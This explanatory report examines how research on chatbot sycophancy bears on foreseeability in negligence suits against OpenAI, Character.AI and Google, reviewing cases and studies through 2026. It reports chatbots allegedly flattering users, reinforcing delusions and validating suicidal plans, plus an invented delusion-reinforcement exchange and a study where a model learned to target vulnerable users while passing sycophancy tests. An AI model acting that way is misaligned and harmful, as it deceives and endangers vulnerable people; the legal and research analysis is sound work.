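# Chatbot sycophancy research and foreseeability in negligence claims

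## What is foreseeability, and why does chatbot sycophancy raise it?

In negligence law, foreseeability is the question of whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated the general kind of harm that occurred. It helps separate accidents that someone must pay for from bad luck, and American courts consider it at several points in the same lawsuit.

Since 2024 the question has also come up in lawsuits against AI chatbot companies, brought by people who suffered breakdowns after long conversations with chatbots and by the families of people who died. Most of the suits are in California and concern ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), ordered twelve of them into a coordinated proceeding, in which one judge manages related California suits before trial. By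 July there were about two dozen, and *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. At the start of December the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

These suits draw on research into sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user even when that makes its answers less accurate or works against the user's interests. The plaintiffs argue that anyone who knew of this tendency could have foreseen the injuries.

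### The elements of a negligence claim

A negligence plaintiff has to prove duty, breach, factual cause, proximate cause and damage. The California Supreme Court's decision in *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011) shows how these elements fit together. In 2004, a truck driver for Ralphs, a supermarket chain, stopped to eat on the dirt beside a California freeway, where a sign read "Emergency Parking Only". Adelelmo Cabral, driving at 70 or 80 miles an hour, veered suddenly off the freeway, probably asleep or ill, hit the back of the truck's trailer and died. His widow sued Ralphs.

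A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care toward a class of people, and drivers owe one to other drivers. Breach is a failure to take the care that a reasonable defendant would have taken, which here was stopping in that spot for a snack. For factual cause, California juries ask whether the carelessness was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The damage was the death and the widow's resulting losses.

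Proximate cause limits liability to the kinds of harm that made the conduct careless. Trucks should not park beside a freeway because cars that leave the road can hit them, so Cabral's death falls within the limit. The textbook chapter *Negligence Torts* describes a house painter who has a mishap with a bucket on a platform. The painter can expect to spoil the car below, but not to give its owner a heart attack, so the heart attack falls outside the limit.

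The jury in the Ralphs case found both drivers careless and put 90 percent of the fault on Cabral. His widow still recovered $475,298 of the roughly $4.8 million in losses the jury found. In California, a victim's own fault can reduce a negligence award without eliminating it.

### Who decides what is foreseeable

Foreseeability first matters when the judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty of care. California law presumes a duty, because section 1714 of the Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. A judge may make an exception after weighing the factors listed in *Rowland v. Christian* (1968). Three of them concern foreseeability: how foreseeable the harm was, how certain it is that the plaintiff was injured, and how closely the conduct and the injury are connected. The rest are policy considerations, such as moral blame, the prevention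 of future harm, the burden on defendants and the community, and the availability of insurance.

At this stage the judge asks broadly whether "the category of negligent conduct at issue" is likely enough to produce the kind of harm that occurred. The lower appeal court had thought the collision with the Ralphs truck too remote to foresee. The California Supreme Court disagreed, observing that drivers leave freeways because they are drunk, distracted, sleepy or sick, or because something breaks. Whether the truck stood six, 16 or 26 feet from the nearest lane made no difference to the duty. The court cited with approval an earlier case in which the court had refused to ask whether anyone could foresee a person being struck while standing precisely "four feet inside the fog line".

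Some American lawyers don't accept this use of foreseeability. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, would keep foreseeability out of the duty question and leave it to juries, on the ground that small changes in the facts can greatly change how much risk a person could foresee. California has kept foreseeability as a major factor in deciding duty.

If the judge finds a duty, the jury then considers foreseeability on the particular facts. Under a footnote in *Ballard v. Uribe* (1986), which California courts still quote, jurors may consider how likely the injury was when they decide whether this defendant was careless and whether the carelessness caused the injury. *Akins v. Sacramento Municipal Utility District* (1992) also distinguishes the judge's general inquiry from the jury's "fact specific" one. In a chatbot case, then, the jury could weigh what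 a company's own testers had reported, when they reported it, and which version of the model they had tested.

Judge and jury both help decide how far liability reaches. The jury decides proximate cause on the evidence, unless reasonable people could reach only one answer, in which case the judge can decide it. The judge also considers the "closeness of the connection" when deciding duty. How far liability reaches matters a good deal in the chatbot suits. Fortune (2025) reported on one involving a woman whose son killed her. The suit alleges that ChatGPT had turned him against her over months of conversation, and that she had never used it herself.

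Justice Groban (2026), writing for the California Supreme Court in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, explained that foreseeability depends on the information available at the time of the alleged negligence, because "with hindsight, everything is foreseeable". A study published in 2026 may therefore help prove that sycophancy causes harm, but it cannot show what OpenAI should have expected in the spring of 2025, when the injuries began according to the first eight suits in the coordinated proceeding.

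### Negligence and strict product liability

The plaintiffs in the same suits also plead strict product liability, under which a maker is liable for a defective product without proof that the maker was careless. California allows strict liability for design defects in most products, with prescription drugs the main exception.

In *Gilead*, the plaintiffs had taken an HIV drug that they conceded was not defective, and they argued that the manufacturer had been negligent in holding back a safer one. They lost because, as Groban put it, a claim for negligent design still requires a defect in the product. The court had "substantial doubt" that a drug maker owes any duty beyond avoiding defects, but it did not finally decide the question.

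Under strict liability, the plaintiffs wouldn't have to prove what OpenAI's staff knew or how carefully they acted, which would help if the company's internal records contain nothing damaging. They also plead negligence because strict liability applies only to products, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Courts have disagreed about whether such software is a product. A federal judge in Florida treated Character.AI, a rival chatbot app, as a product for claims aimed at specific design features, while a California trial judge decided in 2023 that Facebook was more like a service.

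If ChatGPT is a service, the plaintiffs can fall back on the ordinary duty of care under section 1714. But the claim that failed against Facebook was for negligent design, so they would have to present theirs as ordinary carelessness in running a service.

Negligence also appeals to plaintiffs because it centers the trial on what the defendant knew, and the research on sycophancy is most useful as evidence of that knowledge. Knowledge matters in failure-to-warn claims as well, since the plaintiff must show that the maker knew or had reason to know of the danger. Whether a sycophantic design is defective is a separate question with its own tests.

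### Sycophancy and delusion reinforcement

Researchers define sycophancy in different ways. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it narrowly, in a way that is easy to measure, as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals it. Plaintiffs in the lawsuits use the word more broadly, to include emotional validation. The plaintiffs' memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court refers to "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions", which need not involve any false statement.

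An invented exchange shows how ordinary flattery can become something worse. A man tells a chatbot that his neighbor's porch light has been blinking at him in code. The chatbot tells him he is unusually observant. A careful answer would have mentioned motion sensors and loose wiring, and perhaps asked how he has been sleeping. When he writes that his sister thinks he is imagining it, the chatbot replies that the people close to him may not be ready for what he has noticed, and offers to help him keep a log of the signals.

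The first reply is sycophantic. The second is delusion reinforcement, in which a chatbot affirms or elaborates a user's false, fixed beliefs instead of questioning them. A belief is "fixed" if it survives contrary evidence. The sister had supplied such evidence, and the chatbot helped to explain it away. Most sycophancy involves no delusion, as when a chatbot praises a weak business plan or withdraws a correct answer because the user objected.

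Chatbot sycophancy arises partly from how companies train these systems. A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text, which does not make it good at conversation, as Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025) explain in *Ask ChatGPT*. The company therefore uses human feedback to train it further toward answers that people rate highly. Typically, people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. A second model learns from thousands of these choices to score any answer, and the company then adjusts the chatbot to score well without changing it too much. This process can produce flattery even if nobody wants it. If raters pick the agreeable answer slightly more often than its accuracy justifies, the second model learns to score agreement slightly higher, and training the chatbot to score well then makes it more likely to agree.

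OpenAI has described a case of its own, an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI wrote that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). The company released the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concedes that the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", and that such behavior can raise safety concerns, including about mental health.

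*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) suggests that human ratings do not uniformly teach flattery. It examined three collections of ratings and found that the answers people preferred were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest margins often appeared where agreeing with the user was the right thing to do. These findings limit how far human feedback can explain sycophancy, but they probably matter less in court, because a company can see its model flatter people in testing whether or not it knows why the model does so.

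### What the two sides dispute

The plaintiffs argue that chatbots' documented sycophancy makes the injuries predictable. If a company knows that its chatbot validates whatever users tell it, and that some of those users are delusional or suicidal, it can expect the chatbot to validate delusions and despair. In a complaint covered by Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, call his death the predictable result of deliberate design choices. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents several other families, counts another death among the "foreseeable consequences of deploying inadequately tested AI products at scale".

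The defense answers that a general tendency to agree does not predict a particular death. Nearly everyone who receives a flattering reply comes to no harm, and suicide has many causes that a chatbot maker neither creates nor sees. OpenAI's response to the Raine suit lists "unforeseeable use" and misuse among the possible causes of the death (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*). The company also says that Raine had shown significant risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

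Some of this disagreement is about how specifically to describe the harm. Nobody could have predicted which user would die, but the law does not require that, just as it did not require Ralphs to predict that Cabral would be the person harmed. The size of the audience also weakens the defense. The plaintiffs' memorandum cites OpenAI's own figure of more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If a design seriously harmed one user in a million (an invented rate, since nobody has established the real one), that would be 700 people.

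The defense has a better point about the kind of harm. Even at the judge's broad level of description, the conduct has to be likely enough to cause the sort of injury that happened, and bad advice is not the same sort of injury as psychosis or suicide. A finding that a chatbot drops a correct arithmetic answer when the user objects gives its maker little reason to expect a death. The maker has more reason to expect that kind of harm if testers find the chatbot encouraging a user who says that strangers are sending him messages.

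## Which lawsuits raise the question, and what do they say the companies knew?

Claims that OpenAI's testers had found something of that kind are still mostly unproven. The plaintiffs wrote their complaints with little access to the company's internal documents, and based their claims about what it knew on users' chat logs, press reports, former employees and OpenAI's publications.

The date of each injury also affects how a plaintiff can show what the company knew. On April 29, 2025, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too flattering. A plaintiff injured after that can use the acknowledgment as evidence that the company knew of the problem, but one injured earlier needs other evidence.

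### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI was the first US wrongful-death case against an AI company, according to the plaintiffs' memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court. Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, had formed a romantic and sexual attachment to one of them before he died by suicide in 2024, aged 14. Garcia sued the company that October, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where both men had worked. She alleged that Google had held back an earlier chatbot by the two founders over safety concerns. The alleged knowledge therefore concerned humanlike chatbots in general more than sycophancy.

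The defense argued that Garcia had not alleged "a cognizable legal duty" (quoted in George Mason University, 2026), but Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit go ahead in May 2025. Florida law bases duty on whether the defendant's conduct created a foreseeable risk, so her ruling bears on foreseeability. It appears to be the only ruling in these cases that does. She had to take Garcia's allegations as true at that stage. Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle this and similar suits, so no jury weighed the evidence.

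### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first suit of this kind against OpenAI on August 26, 2025. Their son Adam had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it by late fall. He died on April 11, 2025. The family's lawyers at Edelson PC expanded the case that October in the *First Amended Complaint*. The defendants are three OpenAI companies, the chief executive Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors. The Raines plead design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. They also bring claims for unfair competition and wrongful death, and a survival claim, which lets Adam's estate bring the claims he could have brought himself.

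The Raines' most specific allegation about what OpenAI knew concerns its moderation software, which scores messages for signs of self-harm and other problems. They say it flagged 377 messages in Adam's chats, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had also recorded that he was 16, yet the company's systems never stopped a conversation.

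If that is right, OpenAI had information about a particular user in danger, which helps a plaintiff far more than a general finding about flattery. But a score in a database does not mean any employee saw it. The software was also unreliable. By the Raines' own account, it gave a self-harm score of zero to the last photograph Adam uploaded, shortly before he died.

In their complaint, the Raines also allege that Altman moved GPT-4o's launch up to May 13, 2024, to beat a Google event by one day, which cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week. They say he overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They quote an unnamed employee as saying, "We basically failed at the process."

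This is good evidence of haste, if the press reports behind it are accurate, but weaker evidence of foresight. The complaint describes the team whose work was "squeezed" as evaluating catastrophic risks, and it isn't obvious that more weeks of such tests would have revealed that a chatbot was too agreeable with a depressed teenager.

The allegation about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o seems stronger. In August 2025 OpenAI published a system card, or safety report, for its next model, GPT-5, which included test results for GPT-4o. GPT-4o had scored 100 percent on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent one prompt at a time, but only 73.5 percent in conversations of several turns. The Raines infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts, although it had designed the model for long conversations. OpenAI published the lower score after Adam's death,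 so it doesn't establish what the company knew while he was alive, but it suggests what a more realistic test would have shown.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The company said it had learned this "over time" and gave no date. The Raines plead that OpenAI discovered the weakness either during the shortened testing or in the following months. The timing could matter a great deal, because only knowledge from before April 11, 2025 helps them prove that OpenAI should have expected the harm to Adam.

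OpenAI also changed its written rules for the model. Its 2022 guidelines listed self-harm among the content to refuse. In May 2024 it replaced them with the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Under the new rules, ChatGPT should offer crisis resources to people in distress but not "change or quit the conversation". In a February 2025 revision, OpenAI moved self-harm from the list of disallowed content to a section about taking extra care.

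The Raines present this as the deliberate removal of a protection, but the wording they quote is less clear-cut. The 2022 rule covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which does not describe every conversation with a suicidal person. The 2025 version still told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm. Even so, a company that writes rules for conversations with suicidal users has anticipated that such conversations will happen.

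The complaint has less detail on sycophancy itself. The Raines allege that OpenAI engineered GPT-4o to flatter users, and they quote the company's admission that the model "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI made that admission on April 29, 2025, 18 days after Adam died, and it concerned an update released two weeks after his death. The Raines also allege that researchers, journalists and mental-health professionals had warned OpenAI about GPT-4o's agreeableness, without naming anyone or giving dates.

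The plaintiffs also allege "on information and belief", meaning they believe it but cannot yet prove it, that after May 2024 OpenAI could see from its own data that many more users were in crisis, psychotic or talking about harming themselves. If internal records confirm this, they would probably be the best evidence of foreseeability in the case.

### The seven suits of November 2025

On November 6, 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits against OpenAI and Altman in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Relatives brought four of them over the deaths of Zane Shamblin, 23, Amaurie Lacey, 17, Joshua Enneking, 26, and Joe Ceccanti, 48. All four died between June and August 2025. The other plaintiffs, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, survived what their lawyers call AI-related delusional disorder.

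All seven plead strict liability, negligence and unfair business practices. The four families add negligence per se, under which breaking a safety law counts as carelessness. They rely on the California statute that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide, and the Shamblins also invoke the manslaughter statute. On the morning of his death, Shamblin told ChatGPT that it was time to end his life, and it allegedly answered with an affectionate farewell, which *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) quotes. If the log is accurate, ChatGPT validated his intention to kill himself. But the criminal statute may be hard to use because it requires deliberate encouragement, and the reply doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI meant to encourage him.

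The suits make the same argument about what OpenAI knew. In a memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court, their lawyers said that OpenAI had released GPT-4o without reasonable safety testing and had failed to warn of "known hazards". They also called the model's humanlike design "foreseeably harmful to vulnerable users". They cite a 2025 pilot study for that last claim, but it is an odd source for foreseeable harm because it studied chatbots meant to ease the distress of young cancer patients. They have better support for their claim that ChatGPT reinforces delusional thinking, for which they cite a 2023 paper on chatbots and mental health. The memorandum only asked the court to manage the cases together, so it probably does not contain their best evidence.

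These plaintiffs have an advantage over the Raines on timing, because the four deaths came at least a month after OpenAI's April 29 acknowledgment.

### The two suits over Stein-Erik Soelberg

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in the Connecticut home they shared, then killed himself. Their estates have each sued.

First County Bank, acting for Adams's estate, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court that December. According to Hoodline's *San Francisco Lawsuit Says ChatGPT Stoked Deadly Connecticut Family Attack* (2025), the estate alleges that the chatbot reinforced Soelberg's paranoid delusions and redirected them toward his mother. The estate also sued Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer at the time, alleging that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short. Because Adams was not the user, her estate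 has to show that OpenAI could foresee danger to people other than the user.

Soelberg's own estate filed *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation* in federal court on December 29, 2025. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), both suits plead strict liability, negligence, unfair competition, wrongful death and survival claims, but *Lyons* is about whether ChatGPT contributed to Soelberg's suicide. The estate alleges negligent design and failure to warn of the product's risks.

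OpenAI asked the federal court to wait for the state case. On April 13, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused, finding "substantial doubt" that the state proceedings would settle every issue. He decided only whether to defer to the state case and did not rule on duty or foreseeability. The Courthouse News headline, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, makes the ruling sound broader than it was.

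### The filings of 2026

Plaintiffs still name ChatGPT most often, according to Edelson PC (2026), but Google faces suits over its chatbot Gemini. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a father alleges that Gemini deepened his son's delusions before the son died by suicide in October 2025. *Emma v. Google* is another of the year's cases. Families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have sued OpenAI on different grounds. They allege that the company failed to report the shooter after her account was flagged for planning gun violence (Michigan Public, 2026).

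Among the newer suits over sycophancy, Kristie Carrier's includes some of the dates most useful to a plaintiff. Her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal with borderline personality disorder, began using ChatGPT for technical questions in November 2023. Tech Justice Law (formerly the Tech Justice Law Project) and other firms filed the *Complaint* for Carrier in June 2026. It pleads the same seven claims as the Raines' suit. It concedes that when Alice asked in March 2024 how to deal with suicidal thoughts, an earlier model responded well, urging her to call a helpline and consider therapy.

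In the summer of 2025, GPT-4o allegedly suggested a crisis line to Alice, then agreed with her when she objected that such lines were useless. It said that calling one could "feel downright dangerous" and dropped the suggestion for that night, though it gave her a crisis number at other times. Alice died on July 2.

Researchers who measure sycophancy often look for this pattern. By then OpenAI had publicly acknowledged the April problem and its relevance to mental health. The company will presumably respond that it had withdrawn the update responsible two months before Alice died. Carrier alleges that OpenAI kept releasing other updates through July that improved memory and made responses more personal.

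Her complaint also alleges that OpenAI gave GPT-4o a week of safety testing, against more than six months for the earlier GPT-4. One person involved in testing GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. But the complaint takes this, along with a tester's description of the shortened testing as "reckless", from an April 2025 *Financial Times* article. The article appeared eleven months after GPT-4o's launch, and the "reckless" remark seems to have been about a later model. Carrier has better support in sworn testimony from the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's suit against Altman, where Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, said that Altman had lied to her about a model's safety review. Her testimony is evidence about how the company made release decisions, but only indirect evidence about whether it knew about sycophancy.

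Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, had used ChatGPT since August 2023, at first for things like meal plans and powerlifting tips. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* on his behalf, filed in early July 2026, says that on March 1, 2025 he told GPT-4o that he believed he was the "son of man" and that he was worried he was "in a crazy delusion". The chatbot allegedly called his experience a spiritual awakening and told him that "doubt is part of the journey". At the end of the month he attempted suicide. He survived and spent almost two weeks in hospital.

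This is an unusually clear case of delusion reinforcement, since Lines had raised the possibility of delusion himself. He quotes OpenAI's admission about overly supportive responses, but the company made it about a month after his attempt, so he has to rely on the allegations about rushed testing and on what OpenAI's systems had recorded about him, including his bipolar diagnosis. He also pleads negligent undertaking, which holds people who take on a protective task responsible for doing it carefully. The claim fits his allegation that OpenAI advertised that it could review worrying conversations and pass them to trained staff, but did nothing with his.

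Paul Hebert alleges in a complaint filed in San Francisco on May 6, 2026, that OpenAI did not respond to four suicide notifications sent in 2025, according to Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm*. If he can prove that the company received them, he will rely less on research to show that it knew he was at risk.

Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits on October 14, for James Gates, Garrett Works, Mariah Hill and the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died. Mathias's father told KQED that ChatGPT had led his son to believe a person of his character was bound to suffer. The words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, came up 32 times in three of Mathias's sessions.

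### The suits by Florida and eight other states

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate complaints on October 14 that share lawyers and long identical passages. Their main charge is that OpenAI told the public, and parents especially, that its products were safe when they were not (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The alleged harms include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and failing to discourage suicide.

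The eight states treat sycophancy as evidence of intent, alleging that OpenAI used it, along with imitations of human emotion, to manipulate users and make them dependent. They cite statements by whistleblowers and internal watchdogs to argue that the company should have known of the dangers, and they accuse it of rushing from one release to the next with too little testing.

A state can prove that a company misled consumers without proving that it should have foreseen a particular death. These cases may still help the families, because nine state courts will be considering similar claims at the same time, and internal documents made public in one of them could become evidence in San Francisco.

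### Coordination and the rulings so far

The San Francisco Superior Court's order of February 3, 2026 covered the Raine case, the seven November suits, First County Bank's suit and three newer ones. OpenAI supported coordinating the cases, but the Raines and First County Bank opposed it.

Coordination lets the judge decide shared legal questions once, but the cases remain separate, and each plaintiff still has to prove their own injury. The lawyers who requested it expected to question at least 20 company employees and 15 experts for the first eight cases alone. Without coordination, many of those witnesses would have had to testify repeatedly.

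Judge Murphy also paused all twelve cases, including any further "proceedings on pleading challenges", until a trial judge took over. That stopped the demurrers, in which a judge would probably have first considered whether OpenAI owed these users a duty. Judge Ethan Schulman now presides over the proceeding. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that in August he appointed four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, one liaison and a six-member steering committee, and warned them against "undue disagreement or delay".

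In litigation of this size, the plaintiffs often next file a master complaint setting out their shared allegations, and the defendant responds with a demurrer. There was no public sign of a master complaint, a demurrer ruling or a trial date by the start of December 2026. Garcia appears to be the only case in the table with a ruling on foreseeability.

| Case | Injury | Main knowledge alleged | Status |
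|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Death, 2024 | Google's earlier safety concerns | Survived motion to dismiss in May 2025; settlement reported January 2026 |
| *Lines v. OpenAI* | Suicide attempt, late March 2025 | Rushed testing; records of his illness | Pending in San Francisco |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Death, April 11, 2025 | 377 flagged messages; rushed testing; changed rules | In coordinated proceeding |
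| Seven suits of November 2025 | Four deaths, three breakdowns, 2025 | Known hazards; inadequate testing | In coordinated proceeding |
| *Carrier v. OpenAI* | Death, July 2, 2025 | April 2025 admission; rushed testing | Pending in San Francisco |
| *First County Bank v. OpenAI* | Killing of user's mother, August 2025 | Testing cut short | In coordinated proceeding |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | User's suicide, August 2025 | Risks OpenAI failed to disclose | In federal court, alongside the state case |
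| Florida and eight other states | Harm to consumers generally | Whistleblower warnings; inadequate testing | Pending in nine state courts |

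## What had research shown about sycophancy and delusions, and by what date?

Researchers were warning about sycophancy several years before the first of these injuries. Some papers showed only that chatbots flatter people. Others suggested that this flattery could reach people who are easily influenced, and a few suggested that it could worsen psychosis or suicidal thinking.

The publications also differ in how closely they are connected to the defendants. OpenAI wrote some of them, and others describe outside researchers' tests of its models. The only connection to the rest is that OpenAI's staff could have read them.

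### Flattery in laboratory tests

The researcher Ajeya Cotra raised the possibility of sycophancy in a 2021 blog post. Ethan Perez of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, demonstrated it with colleagues in 2022, using test questions that a language model had written. OpenAI had no part in that work. In the tests, an imaginary user described themselves in a way that revealed a view on politics, philosophy or language research, then asked a multiple-choice question. The models tended to choose the answer that matched the user's view. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, called these early tests "proof-of-concept evaluations" and asked whether the behavior also appeared in products already in use.

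OpenAI had a small part in Sharma's study, giving the researchers access and credits through a program for academics. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in October 2023, along with two versions of Claude and Meta's Llama 2.

The researchers first asked the chatbots to comment on math solutions, arguments and poems. The comments were more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. The researchers then asked factual questions and challenged the answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of the questions. In a third test, the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, which reduced accuracy by up to 27 percent. Accuracy fell most for Llama 2 and least for GPT-4. The chatbots also often repeated a user's mistake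 about who wrote a famous poem, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

To find out why, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points. The researchers also tested the model that had scored answers during Claude 2's training, using 266 common misconceptions, each with a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. The model scored that reply higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored the correction higher when it came with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions the reply that agreed with the user still scored higher 45 percent of the time.

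A later study of four sets of ratings, cited in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that preferred answers were only slightly more sycophantic.

By the end of 2023, anyone who followed this research could have known that the models behind ChatGPT sometimes told users what they wanted to hear. In these tests, the models gave wrong answers and undeserved praise for poems, which are much less serious than a suicide. OpenAI can also point out that GPT-4 resisted users' wrong suggestions better than its competitors did.

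### An early warning about psychosis

In August 2023, two months before Sharma's paper appeared, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard of Aarhus University Hospital published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* warning that chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. That harm is much closer to the injuries in the lawsuits than what Sharma's paper described. As Dolan (2025) summarizes the argument in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, talking to a machine that seems alive produces a "cognitive dissonance" that could set off psychosis in a predisposed person, especially if the machine confirms far-fetched ideas.

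Østergaard illustrated this with invented patients. One believed that a foreign intelligence agency was spying on him through the chatbot, and another that he and ChatGPT had devised a plan to save the planet.

The editorial appeared nine months before GPT-4o's launch and 20 months before Adam Raine's death. Of everything published before GPT-4o, it comes closest to describing the harm that the plaintiffs with delusions allege. It also had the least evidence behind it, since there were no verified cases at the time and Østergaard had only tried the chatbots himself. He told Aarhus University, in *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, that his concern began as a "gut feeling". In *Chatbots and delusions* (2025), he wrote that it had been "merely based on speculation".

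Few people seem to have read the editorial at first. Dolan reports that it drew about 100 views a month until the spring of 2025, then more than 1,300 in June, after news coverage of chatbot delusions had increased. OpenAI's staff could have been among the earlier readers, but there is no public evidence that they were.

A psychiatrist's informed guess can still give a company a reason to run a test, particularly if the test is easy to run. Anyone at OpenAI could have typed Østergaard's examples into ChatGPT and read the replies.

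### Dependence and vulnerable users

A year later, OpenAI itself described a related danger, "emotional reliance", in its *GPT-4o system card*, dated August 8, 2024. During early testing, the company had seen people use language that suggested they were forming a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these instances appeared benign but wanted to investigate how such effects might develop over longer periods.

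The section is mostly about GPT-4o's humanlike voice, which OpenAI thought could lead people to trust the model too much. But the company also wrote that a model able to remember details about a user and mention them in conversation created "the potential for over-reliance and dependence". It suggested that socializing with the model might benefit lonely people but reduce their need for human company, and said it intended to study emotional reliance further.

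This is the strongest pre-2025 document on what OpenAI knew, because the company wrote it and based it partly on its own testing. It came out about a month before Adam Raine started using ChatGPT. It is weaker as a warning of his death, because attachment and dependence are different from delusion or suicide, and the section is more about a user's bond with the model than the model's tendency to agree.

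In November 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues published *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, which tested what would happen if a company trained a chatbot directly on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. They started with Llama 3, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and had it talk to simulated users whose reactions came from another model. They trained Llama toward the replies that earned a thumbs-up and away from those that earned a thumbs-down, then repeated the process several times.

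In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for simulated users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, steal or become violent. The users approved of encouragement, and within a few rounds of training the chatbot had learned to provide it. The researchers then made most of the users sensible, so that they rewarded good advice. The rest had backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they still rewarded encouragement. Even when this group made up only 2 percent of users, the chatbot learned to recognize and encourage them while giving everyone else good advice.

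The usual tests did not reveal the problem, as the chatbot that had learned to target the 2 percent scored no worse on Sharma's sycophancy tests than it had before training. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the chatbot's test scores but did little to stop the behavior, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations worked somewhat better, although in a separate ticket-booking task it led the model to a subtler kind of manipulation.

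These results have major limitations. The users were simulated, and the researchers had programmed the vulnerable ones to reward bad advice. They conceded that the simulated feedback was unrealistic in some settings and argued only that a small minority of real people might behave that way. They confirmed the basic effect in Google's Gemma 2 models. OpenAI could have read the paper, but the researchers did not train any of its models.

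Even so, the paper described the danger of a training method about five months before OpenAI released a model trained partly that way. It also gave a reason to worry about a small minority of users even when the average user seems content.

### Chatbots as therapists

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues) appeared in April 2025 and tested how chatbots respond to people who show signs of mental illness. The researchers compared ten professional guidelines and therapy manuals. Under several of these, therapists should not go along with delusions or enable suicidal thinking. A psychiatrist on the team then wrote ten messages, two for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania, and obsessive or compulsive behavior.

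The November 2024 version of GPT-4o answered the delusional messages appropriately only about 45 percent of the time. One message came from a person who wondered why everyone was acting normally "when I know I'm actually dead". None of the models told the person that they were alive, although all asked to hear more. The models responded appropriately to suicidal thoughts around 80 percent of the time, and to mania almost always. Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately to 93 percent of the messages overall, significantly more than any model.

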